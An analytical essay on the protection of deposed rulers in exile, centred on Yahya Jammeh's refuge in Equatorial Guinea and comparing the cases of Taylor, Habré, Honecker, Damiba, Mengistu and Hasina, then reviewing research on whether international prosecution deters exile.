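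The promise to Jammeh's followers was stronger than the promise to Jammeh in that it did not refer to the constitution, but it has done little for those the authorities could reach. Sanna Manjang, who led a death squad called the Junglers, went on the run when Jammeh left. He was in custody in Senegal by November 2025 and back in Gambia the next month. Prosecutors charged him with four murders, including that of the journalist Deyda Hydara, but withdrew the charges in July 2026 while they worked out how to call witnesses, most of whom are alleged Junglers themselves. They expect to refile the charges, and meanwhile a court martial is trying him for desertion, according to Africanews' *Ex-Junglers Commander in Gambia faces military court over desertion* (2026).

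Others had gone further away, to countries that did not shelter them. A Swiss court convicted Ousman Sonko, Jammeh's former interior minister, of crimes against humanity in 2024, and courts in Germany and the United States have sentenced former Junglers. These rulings did not contradict the declaration, which covered only what the Gambian government would do.

### The property

A Gambian inquiry reported in 2019 that Jammeh had owned 281 properties in the country, controlled more than a hundred bank accounts and misappropriated over $300 million. Zane's *How the US seized ex-Gambia President Yahya Jammeh's mansion* also describes how Gambian exiles found his house in Potomac, Maryland. They searched house sale records for a purchase by his wife, noticed a buyer called the MYJ Family Trust and recognised the president's initials. They then drove past the house repeatedly until they saw her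 arrive.

The trust had paid $3.5 million for the house in 2010. Jammeh's salary in the last years of his presidency was at most $65,000 a year, according to the complaint the United States filed in July 2020 to seize the house (The Baltimore Sun, *6 beds, 9 baths, 1 exiled Gambian president*, 2020). An American court ordered the forfeiture by default judgment in May 2022 because nobody had properly contested the case. After the sale, the US Justice Department announced in September 2026 that it would return $2,507,911.73 to Gambia for victims of Jammeh's rule (Guinee360, *Vente de la propriété de Yahya Jammeh à Potomac*). The following month, Gambia's reparations commission said it had received slightly more, $2,573,414.10 (Associated Press, *Funds from sale of former Gambian ruler's US property*, 2026).

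The three bodies had promised to help prevent the seizure of property "lawfully belonging" to Jammeh. The promise no longer applied once an inquiry appointed by his successor concluded that he could not have bought the property honestly. He might have contested the Maryland case, but he would have had to explain where the money came from. The Gambian public has since become more suspicious of the government than of the seizures. In October 2026 a youth movement demanded that Barrow explain the reported mishandling of assets Jammeh looted, according to *Gambian movement demands answers on ex-dictator's assets* (2026), a report by the news agency AFP.

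### The right to return

According to the declaration, Jammeh would "temporarily leave" Gambia and be free to return when he liked. In an audio message that his supporters played in his home village on 26 October 2025, he announced he would return in November. He cited a memorandum of understanding with ECOWAS, the African Union, the United Nations and the European Union, according to The Voice's *The Gambia*.

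The government answered two days later that he was free to come home, like every citizen, but that it would arrest and prosecute him when he did. It denied that any memorandum existed. It said the only document from the time was an unsigned declaration, which was "not a binding guarantee", as The Point's *Govt* reported. This reply fits the declaration's wording well, since the three bodies had promised to work for Jammeh's freedom to enter Gambia but had said nothing about what the police might do once he was there.

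The memorandum and the declaration are probably the same document. In April 2026 a group sympathetic to Jammeh asked the international bodies to enforce what it called a "14-point" memorandum and attached the text, according to Bah's *Group calls on Barrow, Ecowas to revisit MoU on Jammeh*. The declaration has fourteen paragraphs, Chambas had denied that any other document existed, and Jammeh has had good reason to publish another if he has one. The European Union, which Jammeh also named, had no part in the declaration.

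At a summit on 14 December 2025, ECOWAS leaders called Jammeh's audio messages a threat to peace in Gambia and a breach of the conditions of his asylum, according to The Point's *ECOWAS says Jammeh's audio announcements threat to Gambia's peace* (2025). The Joint Declaration does not require Jammeh to stay silent, and it refers to him as a party leader and preserves his rights as one. Equatorial Guinea may have set conditions privately, but if so, it has not enforced them as strictly as Russia seems to with Assad, since Jammeh was still issuing recordings about Gambian politics in September 2026.

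Jammeh has also endorsed Almameh Gibba in the presidential election of 5 December 2026. Gibba promises to make Jammeh's return easier if he wins, according to ABC Color's *Pobreza, corrupción y emigración* (2026). Barrow is seeking a third term and had 37.9 per cent in a poll taken in October and November, ahead of the opposition leader Ousainou Darboe on 24.2 per cent, as The Rio Times reported in *Can Barrow Win a Third Term in Gambia?* (2026). That could be enough, since the candidate with the most votes wins without a second round. Barrow has called reparations his immediate priority and said that prosecutions need thorough investigation, so he does not seem in a hurry to put Jammeh on trial. As of 4 December, the result is not known.

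### Why Equatorial Guinea took him in

Teodoro Obiang, who has ruled Equatorial Guinea since 1979, had little to do with Gambia before 2017, but he knew Jammeh and owned the house next door to his in Potomac. Three days after Jammeh's flight, a government spokesman announced that Equatorial Guinea had offered him asylum and would give him "all the guarantees of security and a peaceful stay", according to Africanews (2017). This promise was simpler than any in the Joint Declaration, and Obiang could keep it without anyone else's cooperation.

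A year later Obiang told French broadcasters that his country deserved congratulations. He said Jammeh had been ready to fight until he telephoned and asked him to give up power. Africanews (2018) reports his view that hosting Jammeh had saved Gambia from a war. Obiang made his offer while Jammeh still held the capital, which supports his account, but he also had an interest in taking credit. The threat of 7,000 soldiers presumably influenced Jammeh more than the telephone call did. An offer of refuge would still have mattered, because the bloc had ruled out letting Jammeh stay and he needed somewhere to go.

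In *Equatorial Guinea and Jammeh's equation*, the Equatoguinean lawyer Olo Fernandes says he believes Obiang also hoped to gain influence. Condé had asked him to take Jammeh in, and by agreeing he could win the trust of other African governments and appear to support democratic transitions, though little else he had done supported that image. Opposition parties in Equatorial Guinea objected, and one argued that Jammeh did not qualify for asylum because he had caused the crisis himself.

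At first, Obiang did not sound certain that he would keep sheltering Jammeh once the crisis had passed. On 17 January 2018 he said that he had given Jammeh no guarantee of immunity and would study any extradition request with his lawyers, though he thought it a bad precedent to pursue a man who had agreed to leave. Nine days later, after meeting Condé, he said he would reject any request, because protecting Jammeh would assure other heads of state that nobody would harass them after they left power. TRIAL International's *Dictator Obiang Cannot “Protect” Yahya Jammeh From Justice* (2018) records both statements.

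Olo Fernandes thinks Obiang's regime fears that giving up Jammeh would set an example others could later apply to it. Russia may be protecting Assad for a similar reason, but Putin has client rulers to reassure. Obiang has few if any, and the ruler most likely to benefit from a precedent of protecting deposed rulers is Obiang himself, or whoever in his circle succeeds him. If this fear is the main reason for sheltering Jammeh, it should last as long as the regime does, whether or not Jammeh is useful or well behaved.

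Equatorial Guinea has neither extradited Jammeh nor put him on trial, although victims' groups argue that the UN Convention against Torture, which it ratified in 2002, obliges it to do one or the other.

### The host or the paper

The declaration covered Jammeh's followers as well as Jammeh himself. Those who were detained were held in Gambia, Senegal, Europe and the United States, where no government was protecting them. Jammeh has lost a house in Maryland but remains free in Equatorial Guinea. The comparison is imperfect because the two-thirds rule also favours him, and some of his associates returned home from Equatorial Guinea voluntarily. Still, it is hard to find anything the declaration prevented Barrow's government from doing to people or property within its reach.

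The declaration may have achieved its purpose before Jammeh boarded the plane, since it stopped the attack and let him leave as a statesman who had chosen peace and would soon return. The promise to protect host countries from pressure may also have made it easier for Obiang to take him in. It is unclear how much Jammeh relied on the declaration. According to Ndiaye, he had asked for immunity and failed to get it, so he probably knew how weak the text was. With his defence chief gone and foreign troops in the country, he might have left even if he had been promised much less.

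Obiang's protection has barely been tested. As of early 2025, according to Olo Fernandes, Gambia had never asked for Jammeh's surrender, and neither ECOWAS nor the United Nations was pressing for it directly. Gambian envoys had visited Equatorial Guinea several times and returned with trade agreements. A funded tribunal with a warrant for Jammeh would put Obiang in a more awkward position, and so might a Gambian president who needed a trial more than Barrow seems to. Obiang is in his eighties, and nobody knows whether his successor would feel bound by what he said in 2018.

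Jammeh is said to be unhappy in Equatorial Guinea. Olo Fernandes describes him as living in luxury near Mongomo, a remote town on the border with Gabon, where most people speak only Fang and there are very few mosques for a devout Muslim. The Alkamba Times' *Exiled Gambian Dictator Yahya Jammeh Vows Peaceful Return Home After 9-Year Exile* (2025) reports that in a statement on 3 November 2025 he thanked Obiang for his "protection" and repeated that he was about to return home under the 2017 agreement. The Gambian government had just repeated that it would arrest him. A year later he was still in Equatorial Guinea.

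## How protection has ended

Jammeh's host has not yet had to choose between protecting him and something it wants more. Other hosts have, and several gave up their guests. Charles Taylor lost his refuge because of outside pressure, Hissène Habré because of his host's legal duty, Erich Honecker because the state sheltering him collapsed, and Paul-Henri Damiba because his host apparently preferred his successor. Mengistu Haile Mariam and Sheikh Hasina kept their refuge through events that might well have ended it.

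The six cases chosen here show what a host had to weigh when it decided whether to keep sheltering a deposed leader. They cannot be used to estimate how often protection fails. They are well known partly because something dramatic happened in them, and few people write about deposed leaders who grow old quietly in exile.

### Outside pressure: Charles Taylor in Nigeria

Charles Taylor started Liberia's civil war as a rebel in 1989, won the presidency in 1997 and backed a brutal rebel movement in neighbouring Sierra Leone. He was in Accra, Ghana, for the opening of peace talks on 4 June 2003 when the Special Court for Sierra Leone, a UN-backed war crimes tribunal, made public its indictment of him. Ghana had promised safety to everyone at the talks, and it flew him home on its presidential plane.

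Hayner (2007), in *Negotiating peace in Liberia*, found that almost everyone who had been at the negotiations later thought the indictment had helped, because it ended Taylor's last foreign support and lowered the morale of soldiers he had not paid for months. Many people had feared it would wreck the talks. On 17 June the warring parties signed a ceasefire that kept Taylor out of the transitional government. One rebel delegate said this clause alone took fourteen days. Fighting continued, and rebels shelled Monrovia, the Liberian capital, for much of the summer.

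Witte (2005) writes in *The Cost of Impunity for Liberian Ex-Leader* that the American and British governments, the United Nations, the African Union and ECOWAS persuaded Nigeria's president, Olusegun Obasanjo, to offer Taylor asylum. Witte had advised the tribunal's chief prosecutor and wanted Taylor in court, but Obasanjo gave much the same account. In *Obasanjo's Statement On Taylor's Disappearance* (2006), he said that Nigeria had consulted the United Nations and the United States and then offered to host Taylor "on behalf of West Africa and indeed Africa". Nobody withdrew the indictment, but "everyone turned a blind eye" to it. Nigeria also had its own reason to want Taylor gone, because its soldiers made up almost all of the West African force trying to secure Monrovia (PBS, 2003). In August the presidents of Ghana, South Africa and Mozambique escorted him to Nigeria.

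The peace agreement of 18 August contained no amnesty and only required the transitional government to consider one. Taylor's safety rested instead on an understanding among heads of state, whose exact terms are hard to establish. The Nigerian government described it publicly shortly before giving him up. According to the text in JURIST's *Charles Taylor transfer statement* (2006), the African Union and ECOWAS could not hand Taylor to the tribunal, and Nigeria would surrender him only to an elected Liberian government that asked for him at a time of its own choosing. Obasanjo told VOA (2006) that Nigeria had promised to let Taylor go if such a government requested it.

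It is unclear whether Taylor had accepted that condition in 2003, or even heard of it. Mail & Guardian's *Nigeria’s ‘betrayal’ of Taylor made in the US* (2006) quotes his spiritual adviser, the evangelist Kilari Anand Paul, as saying Taylor felt betrayed. In return for asylum, Taylor had promised to stay out of Liberian and regional affairs and not to speak to the media. Witte accused him of keeping control of Liberia's embassy in Nigeria, setting up businesses to fund insurgents, and meddling in the parties preparing for Liberia's 2005 election. Obasanjo warned him at least three times but did not expel him.

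Meanwhile the pressure on Nigeria grew. In May 2004 two survivors of amputations by rebels he had backed asked a court in Abuja to lift Taylor's asylum, according to Open Society Justice Initiative's *Anyaele v. Taylor*. The European Parliament called for his surrender in February 2005, and the American House of Representatives did the same in May, the day before Obasanjo visited Washington. According to Witte, American officials then hesitated, fearing that moving Taylor might restart the war and bring calls for American troops, so a plan to have the Security Council compel Nigeria to surrender him made no progress.

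Obasanjo held in this period that he would break his promise only if he saw irrefutable proof of Taylor's continuing crimes or if Liberia asked. A Washington Post opinion piece, reproduced in the University of Texas' *Two reports, one from Washington Post the other from Nigeria*, called such a request unlikely because Taylor was still influential there. But in November 2005 Liberians elected Ellen Johnson Sirleaf president. At Accra, the civil society and party delegates had given her the most votes for interim leader, but the armed factions had passed her over, partly because she might hold them to account.

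That same month the Security Council authorized UN peacekeepers in Liberia to detain Taylor if he entered the country and to send him to the tribunal, according to Human Rights Watch (2006). Returning him to Liberia would now mean handing him to the tribunal, which Nigeria had refused to deal with directly. Johnson Sirleaf made her request on 5 March 2006. She was under great American pressure herself, according to IDSA's *Charles Taylor’s Arrest*. Obasanjo consulted the other leaders involved in the 2003 arrangement, whose only objections concerned timing and continued peace in Liberia. On 25 March he told her she was free to take Taylor into custody.

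Two days later Taylor disappeared from Calabar, the southern city where he had been living. Obasanjo was on his way to meet President Bush. On 29 March customs agents caught Taylor trying to cross into Cameroon, and a Nigerian presidential jet flew him towards Monrovia, where peacekeepers were waiting, according to Mail & Guardian's *Nigeria deports Taylor to face charges* (2006). Years later he testified that he hoped one day to ask Obasanjo face to face to tell the truth about what had happened, MyJoyOnline reported. The tribunal moved his trial to The Hague and convicted him in April 2012 of aiding war crimes and crimes against humanity. It sentenced him on 30 May to 50 years in prison, according to International Justice Monitor.

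If Obasanjo's version of the promise is right, he kept it. The condition gave the decision to Liberians instead of the tribunal or the Americans, which at first seemed to protect Taylor. But Liberia was poor and coming out of a civil war, so it was easier to pressure than Nigeria. The United States had helped arrange Taylor's asylum, but once the war was over it became the main force behind ending it. None of the leaders who had vouched for the arrangement had anything to lose by letting it end.

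### The law: Hissène Habré in Senegal

Habré ruled Chad from 1982 until December 1990, when his former army commander Idriss Déby drove him out. A Chadian commission of inquiry later estimated that Habré's government had killed 40,000 people. He settled in Dakar, Senegal, where President Abdou Diouf let him stay, and he lived undisturbed for nine years.

In January 2000, encouraged by Pinochet's arrest in London, some victims of Hissène Habré, Chad's former president, filed a complaint against him in Dakar. A judge charged him with complicity in torture, but Senegal's highest appeal court threw out the case in March 2001. It held that Senegalese courts could not try a foreigner for torture committed abroad because parliament had never passed a law giving them that power.

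Senegal nevertheless could not simply shelter a suspected torturer like Habré, because it had joined the UN Convention against Torture, which took effect for it in June 1987. The convention requires a state that finds a suspected torturer on its territory to investigate and, if it does not extradite him, to pass the case to its own prosecutors. This duty to prosecute or extradite does not guarantee a trial, because prosecutors may still decide that the evidence is too weak, as they could with any other serious crime.

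In April 2001 Senegal's new president, Abdoulaye Wade, told Habré to leave within a month, but the UN committee that monitors the convention asked Senegal to keep him where a court could reach him. Habré could therefore no longer move to a country more willing to protect him. In September 2005 a Belgian judge issued a warrant for his arrest, on a complaint by victims who included Belgian citizens of Chadian origin, and Belgium asked for his extradition. The Dakar appeal court said it had no power to rule on a request concerning a former head of state. Wade referred the matter to the African Union, which in July 2006 asked Senegal to try Habré "on behalf of Africa". Senegal changed its laws, then said it could not begin the trial until foreign donors had paid for it.

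Belgium sued Senegal at the International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states, in February 2009. In July 2011, while the case was pending, Wade announced that he would fly Habré to Chad, where a court had sentenced him to death in his absence. Wade cancelled the flight within days, after the UN's human rights chief warned that Habré might face torture there.

In *Belgium v. Senegal*, decided on 20 July 2012, the court held that Belgium could sue because every party to the convention has an interest in every other party's compliance, whether or not the victims are its own citizens. The court also held that a lack of money, the rulings of Senegal's own courts and the referral to the African Union did not excuse Senegal. Senegal had a duty to pass the case to prosecutors even if no other state had asked for Habré. That duty covered only torture committed after June 1987,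 a period that included more than three years of his rule. The court unanimously ordered Senegal to send the case for prosecution without further delay unless it extradited him.

The following month Senegal and the African Union agreed to set up a special court inside the Senegalese judicial system. Police arrested Habré in June 2013. On 30 May 2016 the judges convicted him of crimes against humanity, war crimes and torture, and sentenced him to life in prison. He died in August 2021 while serving his sentence.

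The convention already bound Senegal when Habré arrived, so the law alone doesn't explain why his protection ended when it did. Macky Sall defeated Wade in the March 2012 election, and his government was already planning a trial when the court ruled. Sall might have gone ahead without the judgment, but it made it much harder for him to delay as Wade had. Ending the protection also took victims who campaigned for more than a decade and a state willing to sue on their behalf. A host that no state sues can ignore the same duty for a long time. A state can also opt out of the court's jurisdiction when it joins the convention, in which case it still has the duty, but no other state can use the jurisdiction clause to sue it there.

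### The host's own collapse: Erich Honecker in Moscow

Honecker led East Germany from 1971 until his colleagues removed him in October 1989. In November 1990, eight weeks after German unification, a Berlin court issued a warrant for his arrest over the killing of people trying to cross the border to the West. By then he was living in a Soviet military hospital outside Berlin, which German police could not enter.

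On 13 March 1991 the Soviet air force flew Erich Honecker, the deposed East German leader, to Moscow, with little notice to the German government. The Soviet Union said he needed medical treatment. Germany protested that the flight had violated its sovereignty and demanded his return, but the Soviet president, Mikhail Gorbachev, let him stay, although he had always disliked Honecker's resistance to reform.

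Gorbachev could protect Honecker only while he controlled the Soviet state. After hardliners failed to overthrow Gorbachev in August 1991, power passed quickly to the government of the Russian republic under Boris Yeltsin. In November that government ordered Honecker to leave by 13 December or face deportation. He took refuge in the Chilean embassy on 11 December, two weeks before the Soviet Union dissolved.

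Honecker chose the Chilean embassy because East Germany had sheltered many Chileans after Pinochet's coup in 1973, among them Clodomiro Almeyda, who was now Chile's ambassador in Moscow. Germany pressed Russia and Chile to end the standoff. Chile was reluctant to expel a man said to be dying, but Russian doctors reported finding no cancer. On 29 July 1992 Honecker left the embassy, and the Russians put him on a plane to Berlin, where police arrested him.

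Doctors in Berlin found a large tumour in Erich Honecker's liver. His trial opened in November, but in January 1993 Berlin's constitutional court ruled that continuing it would violate his dignity, since he was unlikely to live until the verdict. He flew to Chile and died there in May 1994.

Germany was paying billions of marks to house Soviet troops as they went home, and Russia needed its credit. That helps to explain Yeltsin's decision to expel Honecker, but Gorbachev had needed German money too and had still refused to hand him over. More importantly, Yeltsin had promised Honecker nothing. He had made his career by opposing the Communists and gained nothing from keeping their commitments. Perhaps Gorbachev would also have given way in time, since he had to hold out for only a few months.

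### A host that prefers the successor: Paul-Henri Damiba in Togo

Lieutenant-Colonel Damiba seized power in Burkina Faso in January 2022 and lost it that September to another officer, Captain Ibrahim Traoré. Religious and community leaders brokered a deal in which Damiba agreed to resign on seven conditions, including that he would not be prosecuted. Traoré accepted, and Damiba left for neighbouring Togo.

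Traoré's government later accused Damiba of plotting from exile. In early January 2026 it said it had foiled another coup, which included a plan to kill Traoré, and blamed Damiba. Togo arrested him on 16 January and handed him over the next day, after the appeal court in the capital, Lomé, gave a favourable opinion. Africanews' *Burkina Faso* (2026) cites Togolese television for the handover, and The Independent's *Togo says it has extradited Burkina Faso's former junta leader* cites Togo's justice ministry.

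Togo gave legal reasons, saying that Burkina Faso had offered to do the same for Togo in future and had guaranteed Damiba's physical safety, a fair trial and no death penalty. The request listed mostly financial charges, including embezzlement, corruption and money laundering, along with incitement to commit crimes. But Al Jazeera noted that Burkina Faso had recently restored the death penalty for high treason, and in October AfricaLog's *Le rétablissement de la peine de mort pourrait-il concerner Paul-Henri Damiba ?* (2026) discussed whether it could apply to him. Burkina Faso's government had already broken its promise not to prosecute him, and it now had him in custody.

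Togo's preference for Traoré is an inference, since no Togolese official has stated it. Togo has cultivated the military governments to its north, and landlocked Burkina Faso sends much of its trade through the port of Lomé. Togo also handed Damiba over a day after arresting him, which suggests that the politicians had decided before the judges did. Togo may instead have believed the coup allegations, or at least not wanted Burkina Faso to think it was harbouring a plotter. Damiba had made no known public comment on the allegations. Under either explanation, Togo had to deal with Traoré as a neighbour and had nothing more to gain from Damiba.

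### Mengistu after Mugabe

Mengistu, who led Ethiopia's Marxist military regime, fled to Zimbabwe in May 1991 as rebels closed in on his capital. President Robert Mugabe welcomed him as a friend who had helped Mugabe's guerrillas fight white rule. When Mengistu went to South Africa for medical treatment in 1999, campaigners there demanded his arrest, and he hurried back to Harare. An Ethiopian court convicted him of genocide in his absence in 2006 and sentenced him to death in 2008, but Zimbabwe refused to surrender him.

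In November 2017 the Zimbabwean army forced Mugabe out after 37 years in power. People had assumed for a quarter of a century that Mengistu's safety depended on Mugabe, and Bulawayo24 News' *Campaign to extradite Ethiopia's dictator Mengistu from Zimbabwe* reported that Mengistu's opponents now saw a chance to have him extradited. The new president, Emmerson Mnangagwa, wanted better relations with the West and might have found it useful to give up an elderly man convicted of genocide, but he did not. Reports in the following years still placed Mengistu in Harare, and there is no public sign that Zimbabwe has surrendered him since.

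The coup changed the president but left the ruling party and the army in charge. Mnangagwa had served in Mugabe's cabinets since independence, and many of the generals who put him in office were veterans of the war in which Ethiopia had helped them. The men who replaced Mugabe could feel that they owed Mengistu as much as Mugabe had, whereas Yeltsin owed Honecker nothing. Ethiopia also gave them little reason to reconsider protecting Mengistu, since it had few ways to punish Zimbabwe and Ethiopian governments often had more urgent problems.

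### Hasina in India

Sheikh Hasina had been prime minister of Bangladesh for fifteen years when a student-led uprising toppled her on 5 August 2024. She flew to India in a Bangladeshi military aircraft. India's high commissioner in Dhaka, Dinesh Trivedi, later said that his country had been unprepared and had accepted her out of a neighbour's duty. ABP Live's *'India Was Not Prepared'* quotes him as asking "What was our choice?" when he raised the possibility of refusing the plane permission to land. India also had close relations with her government, so loyalty and surprise may both have influenced the decision.

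Bangladesh's interim government first formally asked India to extradite Sheikh Hasina in December 2024. On 17 November 2025 a tribunal in Dhaka sentenced her to death in her absence for crimes against humanity during the crackdown on the uprising. In February 2026 her old rivals, the Bangladesh Nationalist Party, won an election. The new prime minister, Tarique Rahman, renewed the demand, which India could no longer discount as coming from an unelected caretaker government.

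India and Bangladesh have had an extradition treaty since 2013. It lets India reject a request it considers politically motivated or not made in good faith, according to IANS's *Hasina’s announcement to return to Bangladesh revives debate on ICT trial* (2026). India has neither used that clause nor agreed to extradite Hasina. In October Trivedi said nobody could give a timeframe because a legal process was under way. The Bangladeshi minister Shama Obaed Islam answered that "political intent" was needed too, as ETV Bharat's *Bangladesh Seeks Sheikh Hasina's Extradition From India* (2026) reported. On 15 November Bangladesh's law minister said his country had completed its legal steps and the decision was now India's, according to Outlook India's *Sheikh Hasina Extradition* (2026).

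Russia has called Assad's asylum irrevocable, but India is protecting Hasina without ever refusing to hand her over. Delay avoids an open insult to Dhaka and leaves India free to hand her over later. It has still strained relations. Rahman has not visited India since taking office, despite an invitation, and stayed away from a summit of the BRICS group of emerging economies there in September.

Hasina may now end her own exile. She announced that she would go home on 16 December 2026, the anniversary of victory in the 1971 war of independence, then told supporters in an audio call that she would travel later in the month. Business Today's *Sheikh Hasina to not return to Bangladesh on Dec 16* quotes her as saying she could find no flight for that day. An aide to Rahman replied that officials had cleaned the cell where she would await execution and that television would broadcast her hanging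 live, according to ETV Bharat's *Hasina Says Will Not Return to Bangladesh On Dec 16* (2026). As of 3 December she was still in India.

Bangladesh has refused Sheikh Hasina a passport and insists that she return only through extradition. The government wants to imprison her, but it may not want her to come back leading a crowd of supporters. Her party called a two-day national shutdown at the end of November, and police arrested 11,772 of its leaders and activists that month. India's foreign ministry has said that a citizen's voluntary return is a separate matter from extradition, according to Ajker Patrika's *Sheikh Hasina’s return plan separate from Bangladesh extradition request*. If she leaves voluntarily, India will be rid of the dispute without having extradited her.

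### What separates the cases

Whether protection lasts seems to depend mostly on how much the host needs the deposed leader's successor, how easily others can pressure the host, and whether the promise rests on one leader of the host state or on something that outlasts him.

| Guest | Host's need of the successor | Pressure on the host | Who stood behind the protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor | Small, apart from wanting peace in Liberia | Heavy, above all from the United States | Obasanjo, on a condition that Liberia later met |
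| Habré | Small | Slow but persistent, from victims, Belgium and UN bodies | Presidents who tolerated him |
| Honecker | Large, mainly for money | Heavy, from Germany itself | Gorbachev's government |
| Damiba | Considerable, for trade and border security | Mostly from the successor | No known public promise by Togo |
| Mengistu | Small | Moderate, and Zimbabwe had already fallen out with the West | The ruling party and the army |
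| Hasina | Some, for trade, borders and security | Mostly from the successor, which is much weaker than India | The Indian government |

The governments that succeeded Honecker and Damiba could directly reward or hurt the host country. Liberia could do little to Nigeria, which sheltered Charles Taylor, and Chad could do little to Senegal, which sheltered Hissène Habré. In those two cases the decisive pressure came from outside Liberia and Chad. A ruler who chooses a host only because it does not depend on his successor may therefore overlook a more powerful country that wants him tried.

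A host's ability to resist pressure depends on both its strength and what it stands to lose. India is too large for Bangladesh to coerce, and no great power has seriously demanded Hasina's surrender. Zimbabwe was much weaker, but years of Western sanctions had left it with less to lose by keeping Mengistu. Nigeria had more to lose because Obasanjo wanted good relations with Washington. An isolated host may therefore be able to hold out longer than a respectable one, even if it is weaker.

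A leader's personal promise of protection is risky because the leader may lose power, as Gorbachev did. But Obasanjo was still president when he ended Taylor's protection. Habré's protection survived one change of president and ended after the next. After a change of leader, protection seems to depend on whether the new leader shares the old one's reasons for giving it, as Mnangagwa largely did and Yeltsin did not.

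These conditions are hard to separate with so few cases. A collapsing host state is usually also short of money and open to pressure, as Russia was in 1991, so Honecker's return to Berlin fits all three explanations. Mengistu's case is more useful because only the host country's leader changed. It suggests that Assad's prospects after Putin will depend more on whether the next Russian president comes from the same circle and still wants clients than on Putin's departure itself.

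## Whether international prosecution has closed off safe exile

Charles Taylor and Hissène Habré both found refuge abroad but still ended up in prison. Rulers responsible for mass killings may therefore decide that it is safer to stay and fight. There is fairly good evidence that such rulers have gone into exile less often since 1998, but the effect of this change on wars and massacres is much less certain.

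### What changed in 1998

In July 1998 governments meeting in Rome adopted a treaty to create the International Criminal Court (ICC), a permanent court that tries individuals for genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity. Three months later British police arrested Pinochet in London, where he was having medical treatment. A Spanish court wanted to try him for abuses under his rule in Chile. It relied on universal jurisdiction, the principle that any state may try the gravest crimes wherever they happened and whoever committed them. Britain's highest court ruled that a former head of state had no immunity for torture, but the government eventually sent Pinochet home, judging him too frail to stand trial.

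The ICC began work in July 2002 and can try only crimes committed since then. The accused must be a citizen of a member state or have committed the crime on a member's territory, unless the UN Security Council refers the situation to the court. The court has no police and depends on its members to arrest suspects.

Neither development put sitting rulers in much danger, because they still had armies. The ICC issued a warrant for Omar al-Bashir of Sudan in 2009, and he stayed in power for another ten years. A ruler who has gone abroad depends on a host that usually gets little from him. *The Price of Justice* (Krcmaric 2014) argues that even mild foreign pressure can persuade such a host to give him up. The threat of prosecution therefore grows when a ruler leaves office, which gives him a reason to stay.

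In that draft, Krcmaric credited the change to Pinochet's arrest alone, because the ICC treaty was not yet in force. In a later summary, he cited both the arrest and the treaty's adoption. The two events were three months apart, so yearly data cannot separate their effects.

### How often culpable leaders still leave

Krcmaric (2018), in *Should I Stay or Should I Go?*, found that rulers who had presided over atrocities used to go into exile at almost the same rate as other rulers, but are now about six times less likely to do so.

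For an earlier version of this result, in the 2014 draft, he counted a ruler as culpable if state agents had deliberately killed at least 1,000 noncombatants from a particular group in a sustained period of violence. The label applied from the first year of the killing until the ruler left office. Sékou Touré, who ruled Guinea from 1958 to 1984 and presided over mass killing from 1960 to 1980, counts as culpable from 1960 to 1984. Yahya Jammeh, whose state killed far fewer people, would not count, although a tribunal may one day try him.

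Each observation in the draft was a leader-year, meaning one ruler in office for at least part of one year. The table shows the draft's main estimates converted into ratios.

| | 1960–1997 | 1998–2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Leader-years | 5,257 | 2,224 |
| Odds of exile for culpable leaders, compared with others | 0.93 | 0.12 |
| Pairings of a government and a rebel group | 268 | 94 |
| Rate at which conflicts ended under culpable leaders, compared with others | 0.79 | 0.52 |

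A ratio of 1 means no difference. Both ratios for the earlier period are close enough to 1 that the gap could be due to chance, while both ratios for the later period are statistically significant. The later difference in exile was just over sevenfold in the draft and sixfold in the published article.

The size of the effect is very uncertain. The draft's standard error implies that culpable leaders' odds of exile after 1998 could have been from about one and a half to forty times lower than other leaders'. The range is wide because exile is rare and few culpable leaders chose it. *The Mechanism*, the chapter on exile in Krcmaric's later book, calls Taylor "one of the few" who did so after 1998. The chapter also reports that culpable leaders fled more often than others before 1998, whereas the article found almost no difference.

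Rulers who had not committed atrocities kept going into exile at nearly the same rate, which is evidence against explaining the fall by the end of the Cold War. The superpowers did lose a reason to shelter their clients, but that should have made exile harder for all rulers, unless the superpowers had been especially willing to take in the most brutal ones. Krcmaric also found no link between atrocities and exile in the years 1989 to 1997, although that period may be too short to reveal one. He then used a statistical test to find the year in which culpable leaders' exile rate changed most sharply, and the result was 1997.

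Rulers who commit mass killings despite the threat of prosecution may be more reckless, and reckless rulers may be less inclined to flee. Krcmaric modeled the decisions to kill and to flee together, and found no sign that recklessness explained his result.

### Longer wars and fewer atrocities

*The Justice Dilemma* (Krcmaric 2020) argues that the fear of prosecution leads rulers who have already committed atrocities to fight on, because exile is no longer safe for them. The same fear may deter other rulers from committing atrocities, because they want to keep exile as an option.

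In the earlier worked example, a losing ruler preferred exile as long as the chance of his host surrendering him was below 50 per cent. If foreign courts raise that chance from 10 to 60 per cent, he will fight on, even though he is no more likely to win. His opponents can't solve this by leaving him unindicted during the talks, because a court may charge him afterwards.

The draft's evidence on civil wars fits the first effect. From 1998 to 2010, conflicts under culpable leaders ended at about half the rate of others, after Krcmaric allowed for rebel strength, foreign support, mountainous terrain and national income. But these conflicts may also have ended more slowly before 1998, and a rough comparison of the two estimates suggests that chance could explain the difference between the periods. It is therefore fairly clear that culpable leaders now fight longer wars than others, but less clear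 that this began in 1998. For exile, the same kind of comparison suggests that chance is unlikely to explain the change.

The evidence for deterrence comes from Krcmaric's 2015 dissertation, also called *The Justice Dilemma*, which found that leaders were about five times less likely to commit mass atrocities after 1998 than before. Because the threat of future prosecution applied to all leaders after 1998, it is hard to tell how much of the fall came from other changes in the same years. The exile result is more convincing because it compares rulers who had committed atrocities with rulers who had not, and whom courts had little reason to pursue.

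Larcom and colleagues suggest that the threat of prosecution deters some people from becoming dictators but could also make some dictators behave worse. In their model, foreign governments lose credibility if they promise to prosecute a dictator and then let him go, so they let him go only if he is doing enough harm. A dictator who wants a safe exit may therefore commit more atrocities than he otherwise would.

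The main example is Joseph Kony, whose Lord's Resistance Army fought the Ugandan government. After the ICC charged him in 2005, he refused to sign a peace agreement in 2008 unless the ICC dropped the case, and at the end of that year his men killed at least 800 people in about three weeks. But Uganda and its neighbours had attacked his camps ten days before the killings began, so he may have wanted revenge rather than a better offer.

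### Gilligan's model and the price of sheltering

Gilligan (2006), in *Is Enforcement Necessary for Effectiveness?*, argued that a court without police would not lengthen any dictator's rule. He modelled a leader and a foreign state that could offer asylum, then added a court to which the leader could surrender.

If a leader would accept asylum but not prison, a foreign state can still offer him asylum, so he leaves whenever he would have left without the international court. If he is so likely to lose power that he would rather go to prison than stay, the foreign state has no reason to offer asylum, and the court punishes a leader who would once have lived comfortably abroad. The prospect of this punishment deters some atrocities.

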